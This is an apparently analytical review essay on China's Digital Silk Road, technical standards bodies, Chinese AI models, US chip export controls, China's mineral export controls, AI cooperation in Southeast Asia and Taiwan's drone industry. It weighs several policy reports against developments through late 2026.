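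Matt Turpin proposes that democracies respond by combining defensive measures with a digital system of their own that other countries would want to join. The earlier chapters make more specific recommendations. Hoffman wants governments to identify which datasets have strategic value and to consider a supplier's home country when assessing the supplier. De La Bruyère wants more openness in standards bodies and more coordination between governments and companies, because she thinks competing with China over the number of seats would fail.

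### Technical standards as a test

The report's argument is best tested on technical standards, because China has published plans for them and outsiders can count the results. A technical standard is a shared specification, such as 4G, that lets equipment from different makers work together. If a standard includes a company's patented technology, everyone who uses the standard must pay that company for a licence. In 2015 China's State Council set a goal of taking part in at least half of all drafting and revision of international standards by 2020. The government also pays companies to propose standards and trains their delegates.

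De La Bruyère and colleagues give these figures for China's place in the main bodies:

| Body | Field | China's position around 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Industry in general | Second to Germany in committee secretariats |
| International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | Electrical technology | Behind six other countries in leadership posts |
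| Joint committee of ISO and IEC | Information technology | Leads none of 22 subcommittees and 3 of 17 working groups |
| ITU-T, part of a UN agency | Telecommunications | 34 of 225 management posts, the most of any country |
| 3GPP | Mobile networks | 15 of 44 chairs and vice chairs, against 9 for the United States |

China's influence in international standards bodies is growing. The number of ISO secretariats it holds rose by 73% between 2011 and 2020. But Chinese-led standards still made up only about 2% of the international total, and China leads in telecommunications, where its manufacturers are strongest. De La Bruyère herself suggests that industrial strength partly explains this lead, along with the ITU's practice of admitting companies as members. With a company like Huawei, China would probably hold many of its posts in these bodies even without a national strategy.

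She also finds that about half of the ISO committees with Chinese secretariats published a standard proposed by China in 2019 or 2020, compared with a quarter of all committees. This could mean that running a committee brings influence, or that China seeks secretariats in fields where its companies already have a lot to propose.

The best evidence of coordination comes from a 2016 meeting in Reno, where 3GPP delegates chose between methods of correcting errors in 5G signals. Almost all the Chinese companies backed the method that Huawei favoured for the control channel. Du Chuanzhong of Nankai University, whose account de La Bruyère quotes, says that they coordinated "tacitly" and attributes this to nationalism. He is describing bloc voting, but he doesn't say that Beijing ordered it.

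Baark (2024), in *China's Digital Silk Road*, discusses an analysis of the international working group on safety tests for self-driving vehicles, in which China had a leading role. China's standards bureaucracy helped the country's representatives prepare strong proposals, but China does not appear to have packed the group or forced its own standards on it. China's funded national plan for standards has made it better prepared and better represented, but the evidence that the plan has given Beijing control is weak.

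### Is there a central plan?

It is hard to find even a plan for the Digital Silk Road as a whole. Oreglia and Zheng, in *The Digital Silk Road between National Rhetoric and Provincial Ambitions*, collected 31 national and 130 provincial documents issued between 2015 and July 2022. The first national plan devoted 56 of its 5,598 English words to the subject. Ministries then competed for control of the initiative and published lists of topics that included almost no projects. After 2019 the central government largely lost interest, while provinces used the phrase "Digital Silk Road" to justify their own digital plans.

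Guangxi, a southern province with little technology industry, proposed the one prominent project, an "information harbour" to link China with the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Central leaders praised the idea but did not fund it, and the provincial government admitted that the ASEAN partners it had hoped for never appeared.

Cheng and Zeng (2023), in *"Digital Silk Road" as a Slogan Instead of a Grand Strategy*, dispute Hemmings's essay and others like it. They argue that "Digital Silk Road" is a slogan vague enough for companies to attach their own business plans to it. The original Belt and Road favoured state-owned builders of railways and ports and left out private technology companies. Alibaba's Jack Ma complained in 2017 that the initiative needed private firms too. When such companies announce that they are building the Digital Silk Road, Cheng and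 Zeng see a political gesture and little evidence of why the companies invest abroad.

Both studies are persuasive about the initiative but prove less about Beijing's aims in general. Oreglia and Zheng searched mainly for documents that use the initiative's various names, and the state can pursue standards or finance a data centre without using any of them. The Cameroonian data centre, for example, did receive money from a state bank. Others still disagree with the two studies. The DFRLab (2026), a research group that studies digital threats to democracy, treats the Digital Silk Road as a central channel of Chinese influence that can lock countries into Chinese technology. In Tech Policy Press' *Understanding the Digital Silk Road*, Michael Caster of the free-speech group Article 19 takes a position in between, calling it a patchwork of policies and investments that nonetheless serves Xi's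 ambition to make China a technological superpower.

Developers in China must file public-facing generative AI models with regulators before launch. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records, running to November 2025, and found that private companies had developed and deployed most of the models, with state-owned firms and public laboratories in a secondary role. The leading companies did not all pursue the same goal. Alibaba concentrated on shopping and Tencent on entertainment, their existing businesses.

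Five provinces and cities accounted for more than 80% of the activity, partly because local governments competed for it with subsidies. Between 2023 and 2025, one Shanghai district raised its maximum reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000). Some filings may therefore reflect subsidies more than innovation.

Qian's evidence counts against the idea of a single national AI programme. It is less informative about expansion abroad, because the registry excludes overseas operations, military research and most updates to existing models. The registry also slightly supports the opposing view, since a government that can review every public AI model before release has considerable power over private companies, even if it doesn't tell them what to build.

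In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) combines the two pictures with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The state plans power stations, moves data centres to western provinces where electricity is cheap, and steers state-linked buyers from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Companies then compete under these conditions.

Yu's account also offers mixed evidence for de La Bruyère's claim that innovation may no longer decide the contest. China's huge electricity supply supports her view that industrial capacity matters. But in September 2026 imported chips still dominated the most advanced work, despite years of state support for domestic ones. China has the size, the central direction and the factories, but it lacks a technology that others invented. Xi warned of this dependence in a 2016 speech that de La Bruyère quotes, comparing an internet company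 that relies on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundation.

### What host countries want

Governments that buy Chinese technology have their own aims. Huawei opened a phone assembly plant in Algeria in 2019, and Oreglia and Zheng think Algeria's ban on imported phones is a more likely reason than any Silk Road agreement. If so, Algeria used access to its market to get a factory. Hoffman notes that Huawei's "safe city" projects in Pakistan ran into political, technical and financial trouble, so a signed contract doesn't prove that a system works, let alone that China controls it.

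In Rolland's own volume of case studies, Adam Segal finds that cyber sovereignty is spreading partly because of Chinese persuasion, but also because more governments want tighter control of the internet to counter threats they perceive themselves. In the same volume, Adam Cathcart writes that South Korea's leaders have tried to keep a middle course between Beijing and Washington. Chris Horton describes how Cambodia's then prime minister, Hun Sen, spent decades playing foreign patrons against each other before aligning firmly with China. He gained investment and support for his rule, but Cambodia became dependent on China.

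*China's Digital Ambitions* has a good reply to all this in Hoffman's chapter. Companies may expand abroad purely for profit, she writes, but the state can still use their success "if and when it chooses". On this view, the important question about a data centre in Kenya is who can compel the company that built it, not whether Beijing planned it. The fragmented industry that Qian describes is no objection, because competing firms are all subject to the same laws.

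This claim is more modest than the one in the introduction, where de La Bruyère judges that China is "strategically and deliberately" using the digital revolution to gain control over international resources and markets. It is also much easier to defend, and it leads to different policy. The United States would have reason to oppose every Chinese project if they were all part of one strategy. But if the danger lies in what a supplier could do under Chinese law, governments can concentrate on the networks and data centres where access would do most harm, and worry less about the rest.

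## Reports on Chinese AI, export controls and Southeast Asia

De La Bruyère and her co-authors worried about what Beijing could do with technology that other countries depend on. NBR's more recent papers on AI describe dependence on both sides. Chinese developers want American chips, American manufacturers need Chinese minerals, and Southeast Asian governments want AI from both countries without depending too much on either. The papers contain forecasts and proposals specific enough to check against the many developments since their publication.

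### Chinese AI in 2024 and since

*China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer, 2024) surveyed the industry in June 2024, when about fifty Chinese companies were developing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Paul Triolo worked for the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group and Kendra Schaefer for the research firm Trivium China. Both firms sell advice on China, which gave the two unusual access to the industry but also a commercial stake in the subject. They relied on conversations with Chinese AI companies, those companies' claims about themselves, and benchmarks, which they warned that developers can game.

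Private firms did most of the AI development in China, funded by venture capitalists and large technology companies such as Alibaba. In the United States, a few rich companies dominated instead. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, thought China needed only two or three really good models.

The main problem for all of these companies was access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train most large models. The United States barred sales of the best GPUs to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the aims included slowing the training of China's most advanced models.

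Triolo and Schaefer expected the rules to constrain Chinese companies gradually. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had stockpiled enough GPUs for several years, and the industry could train most kinds of model for another twelve to eighteen months. Start-ups felt the shortage first because they rented computing capacity from the big platforms. By one estimate, the price of renting it had risen 50% since the previous summer. The rules would have a greater effect later, as American companies assembled clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of newer GPUs. Huawei was the only plausible domestic supplier, and its manufacturer, SMIC, was struggling to make enough advanced chips.

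In the meantime, Chinese firms could keep up by using Western open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many built products on Meta's Llama models. If Western companies stopped releasing such models, the authors thought, Chinese developers would have to get better performance from smaller ones.

Seven months later DeepSeek, which was missing from Triolo and Schaefer's list of leading start-ups, released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by Futurism. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800s, a chip that Triolo and Schaefer had listed among China's stockpiles. Their account of the hardware therefore held up well, but they had expected scarcity to produce small models suited to particular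 uses, and R1 competed with the best general ones.

They also missed how quickly the dependence on Llama would reverse. In 2024 they saw no clear Chinese counterpart to Meta, and the Chinese industry feared losing access to foreign models. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that these models let Chinese factories and logistics networks adopt AI cheaply, an advantage that better American benchmark scores would not cancel. Beijing may not keep the models open, though. Hsu writes in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that officials have reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to some of them.

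The remaining gap is hard to measure. In March 2026, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, according to Stanford figures reported by Fortune (2026). The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Votes on everyday questions can also miss differences on long or difficult tasks. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models were still American, and the best Chinese open-weight models were some months behind. In April 2024, Alibaba's co-founder Joe Tsai had put the gap at two years.

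The gap narrowed while the controls were in force, but that doesn't show the controls failed. Nobody knows how far Chinese companies would have got with all the GPUs they wanted, and distillation of American models probably accounts for some of their progress. Compute was still scarce in July 2026, when Triolo attended an AI conference in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry working around the shortage. Chips are not the only reason for the remaining gap, since American private investment in AI was more than twenty times China's in 2025.

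Triolo and Schaefer also argued that excluding China, especially Chinese companies, from talks on AI safety would almost certainly be counterproductive. No Chinese firm then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The rise of Chinese open-weight models strengthens their case, because safety rules agreed without Chinese developers would now not cover many of the models that people can download. However, Beijing could use such talks to press for easier access to chips. Governments have also moved slowly. AI governance was still only a possible topic for the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi expected in September 2026.

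### American chip controls in 2026

Washington loosened its controls in 2026, then tightened them again. In January the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell processors, and began to consider them case by case. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 of them. The public learned these figures in November, when a congressman released the licence records, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced.

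Deliveries on that scale could have greatly eased the shortage that Triolo and Schaefer described, but they did not happen. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

Triolo and Schaefer had also noted that a Chinese company could get around the controls by renting forbidden GPUs from a cloud provider, although they thought most Chinese firms had no need to. The US government became more concerned as it investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that gives Chinese firms remote access to advanced chips and may have diverted some to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales to third-party data centres abroad to stop companies based in China from using American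 chips there to train advanced models. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department skipped the usual public comment period.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four days later that no further restrictions were needed. But by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the package.

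### Predicting China's mineral controls

China has its own export controls on raw materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In NBR's *Charting China's Export Controls* (Special Report 115, January 2025), Emma Rafaelof, Taylore Roth, Mykael SooTho and John VerWey tried to predict which materials Beijing would restrict next. All four worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab.

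The paper argues that in 2023 China began using its formal licensing system to retaliate against American chip controls. The timing fits, since Beijing announced restrictions on graphite on 20 October 2023, within a week of Washington's tighter chip rules, and banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after another round of American controls. Trade data are stronger evidence. After China required licences for gallium and germanium, sales to Germany and Japan fell and then resumed, but when the paper was written, none had reached the United States in 2024, or the Netherlands, which had joined the American controls on chipmaking equipment. Graphite sales recovered even to American buyers, so officials were evidently choosing which customers to punish, and for which materials.

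To predict the next targets, the authors gave each of sixteen minerals a score with four components. Antimony, a metal used in ammunition, shows how the scoring works:

| Component | Possible points | Antimony | What the points mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's dominance of production | 0 to 5 | 3 | China produces more than half of the world's supply, but not more than three-quarters |
| China's reliance on exports | −5 to 0 | −1 | China exports at least a quarter of its output, but less than half |
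| Priority for the US government | 0 to 11 | 7 | Fits a place on two defence lists (three points each) and federal investment of at least $50 million (one point) |
| Chokepoint in American supply | 0 to 5 | 3 | Supply is fairly concentrated, and China's share is above 20% |
| Total | | 12 | |

The second component is negative because a ban hurts Chinese companies that can't easily sell elsewhere. The fourth uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of all suppliers' squared market shares. Four equal suppliers give 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and a monopoly gives 1. A mineral gets five points if the index is at least 0.25 and China's share is above 33%. It gets three if the index is at least 0.15 and China's share is above 20%, and one if China has 10% of the market, whatever the index.

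The authors call the method "not statistically rigorous" but see some merit in it, because they had identified antimony as a top target in a draft before Beijing restricted it in August 2024. In the published scores, however, antimony ranks only eighth of sixteen, behind manganese, cobalt and nickel. Gallium, one of the first minerals that Beijing restricted, ties for second-lowest with 9 points.

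The method scores gallium too low. Gallium gets one point as a chokepoint and only three for Chinese dominance, though China makes almost all of the world's raw gallium. The United States buys most of its gallium as finished wafers from countries such as Germany and Japan, so import figures can understate its dependence on China further up the supply chain. Full marks on both components would raise gallium to 15, ahead of antimony and germanium.

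The controls of 2025 are a better test, because Beijing announced them after the report came out. In February China began requiring export licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. In April it added seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strongest magnets. In October it announced rules on five more rare earths and, for the first time, on foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, similar to the rules Washington has long used for chips.

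| Mineral | Score | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | 17 | Licences required for seven elements; October 2025 rules suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Graphite | 17 | Licences required since 2023; stricter checks on sales to the US suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Tungsten | 14 | Licences required since February 2025 |
| Germanium | 14 | Ban on sales to the US suspended until 27 January 2027 |
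| Antimony | 12 | Ban on sales to the US suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Gallium | 9 | Ban on sales to the US suspended until 27 January 2027 |

The results for rare earths and tungsten count in the method's favour. Of the sixteen minerals, twelve were not yet under the controls that the authors describe, and rare earths and tungsten were among the five of those twelve with the highest scores. But two minerals picked at random from the twelve would both be in the top five about 15% of the time, and the other four metals restricted in February were not on the list. The method also treats rare earths as a single item and does not predict when Beijing will act or what form the rules will take. It is a reasonable first list of minerals to worry about, which is roughly what the authors claim.

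The suspensions date from a deal that followed Trump and Xi's meeting in South Korea in late 2025. China paused the October rules for a year and, on 9 November 2026, extended the pause by two months (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The April licensing rules remain in force (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). So does a ban on sales to American military users, although on 24 November Beijing extended its pause on the wider ban on gallium, germanium and antimony (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). That extension came eight days after Washington's new rule on data centres. The pattern of 2023 and 2024 suggested that Beijing might retaliate, but it evidently valued the trade talks more.

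Restrictions also hurt China, because customers look for other suppliers, according to the report. The owner of a zinc smelter in Tennessee, for example, plans to build a $150 million plant to recover gallium and germanium. China's bans on exporting magnet-making technology could also stop its own companies from building factories near foreign customers. But China can flood the market, which is a serious risk for new producers. Swings in the Chinese price largely drove gallium producers in Germany, Kazakhstan and Hungary out of business between 2013 and 2016. According to the report, potential entrants may need price supports, which would make independence from China a continuing expense.

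### AI in Southeast Asia

Southeast Asian countries are more customers than suppliers in this contest. Cory, the NBR fellow who also works for the consultancy Crowell Global Advisors, argues in *Codeveloping the Model* (2025) that China has won attention there by building things while the United States has mostly offered principles.

Cory's main example is an AI cooperation centre that China opened in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi. The centre has signed more than 65 projects, 16 of them with partners from ASEAN, and collected over 450 possible uses for AI in fields such as health care, transport and farming. He also cites twelve overland cables between Guangxi and ASEAN countries. American officials, by contrast, have agreed a digital work plan, a leaders' statement on trustworthy AI and a dialogue on cyber policy. The Trump administration has since cut some of the programmes behind this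 work, including a digital policy project in the Philippines.

The Nanning figures are weaker evidence than they look. They come from the Guangxi government, which wants to attract business, and only a quarter of the projects involve an ASEAN partner. Signing a project is also easier than running one. Guangxi's earlier "information harbour", which Cory calls a flagship of the Digital Silk Road, had trouble attracting the ASEAN partners it was meant for. Cory's point about the difference in approach is better supported. According to testimony from Brookings, China's "AI Plus" programme aims to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. A government can show that kind of project to voters. John Lee of the Hudson Institute likewise writes in a 2026 brief that China offers the region immediate benefits. Google, which sells cloud services in the region, sponsored his research.

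Cory wants Washington to make ASEAN a priority for its programme to export the "AI stack", the layers from chips and data centres to models and applications that an AI service needs. His main proposals are:

- Put the president's science adviser or the commerce secretary in charge of talks with ASEAN, since China already sends ministers.
- Find out which parts of the American stack each country needs, and let local firms supply the rest.
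- Give selected ASEAN projects preferential access to American compute, and explain how providers will manage access to the most advanced services.
- Finance undersea cables and data centres through the US International Development Finance Corporation.
- Set up a team to make counter-offers when another country is about to win a contract.

Southeast Asian governments may not want this much American technology, even on good terms. Vietnam's draft AI law would make developers of general-purpose models disclose their training data, and a related bill would require permission to send important data abroad. Indonesian officials speak of "technological sovereignty". Cory argues that such rules would cut local companies off from the best tools, and that countries can gain more control by developing AI jointly with American firms.

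He has a point that a small country that shuts out foreign cloud services may not get equivalent ones at home. But the openness to foreign companies that he calls "enlightened" sovereignty also suits American cloud providers. He even proposes a rapid-response process for when ASEAN governments draft laws that could obstruct American AI. A government that wants control of its own technology might reasonably see that process as the kind of foreign influence it is trying to avoid.

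Cory also acknowledges that potential customers fear losing access to American compute, and the chip rule of November 2026 has since given them more reason to. It requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. The Megaspeed case suggests that the concern is real, and the rule does not ban sales. Still, it covers Singapore and Malaysia, where Cory finds the American stack most fully established in ASEAN. Customers there had no chance to comment on the rule before they learned of it, and Cory had warned that this kind of unpredictability would damage trust.

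### Taiwan's technology policy

Nearly all of these plans depend on Taiwan. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, produces about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to NBR's *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*. The commentary includes a proposal for a "technology security alliance" between Taiwan and the United States, a hybrid of NATO and the North American trade agreement NAFTA. The reasoning is that China's need for TSMC's chips helps deter an invasion, but a Chinese AI chip as good as Nvidia's would remove that need. This complicates the case for export controls, because denying China foreign chips gives it more reason to develop its own.

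In January 2026 Taiwan signed a joint statement endorsing Pax Silica, the Trump administration's initiative to secure the AI supply chain (Stimson Center, *The AI Inflection Point*). That month NBR's journal *Asia Policy* ran a roundtable on Taiwan's opportunities and problems in critical technologies. One contribution, *Spurring Lift-Off* (Danielsson 2026), is about military drones, an industry into which Taiwanese universities and a state weapons institute are trying to bring AI. Lotta Danielsson is executive vice president of the US-Taiwan Business Council, which exists to promote this kind of trade.

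Taiwan's government wants the island to become a centre for making unmanned weapons without Chinese parts. American officials have long urged Taiwan to buy large numbers of cheap, mobile weapons, and drones fit that description. The US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 also directs the Pentagon to work with Taiwan on developing and producing them. Danielsson thinks the main obstacles are within Taiwan. She wants Taiwan to certify suppliers as "non-red", meaning free of Chinese involvement, and to extend security clearances beyond the large, formerly state-owned companies, so that American partners can share designs with smaller firms without exposing those designs to Chinese espionage. Taiwan is also short of airspace to test drones.
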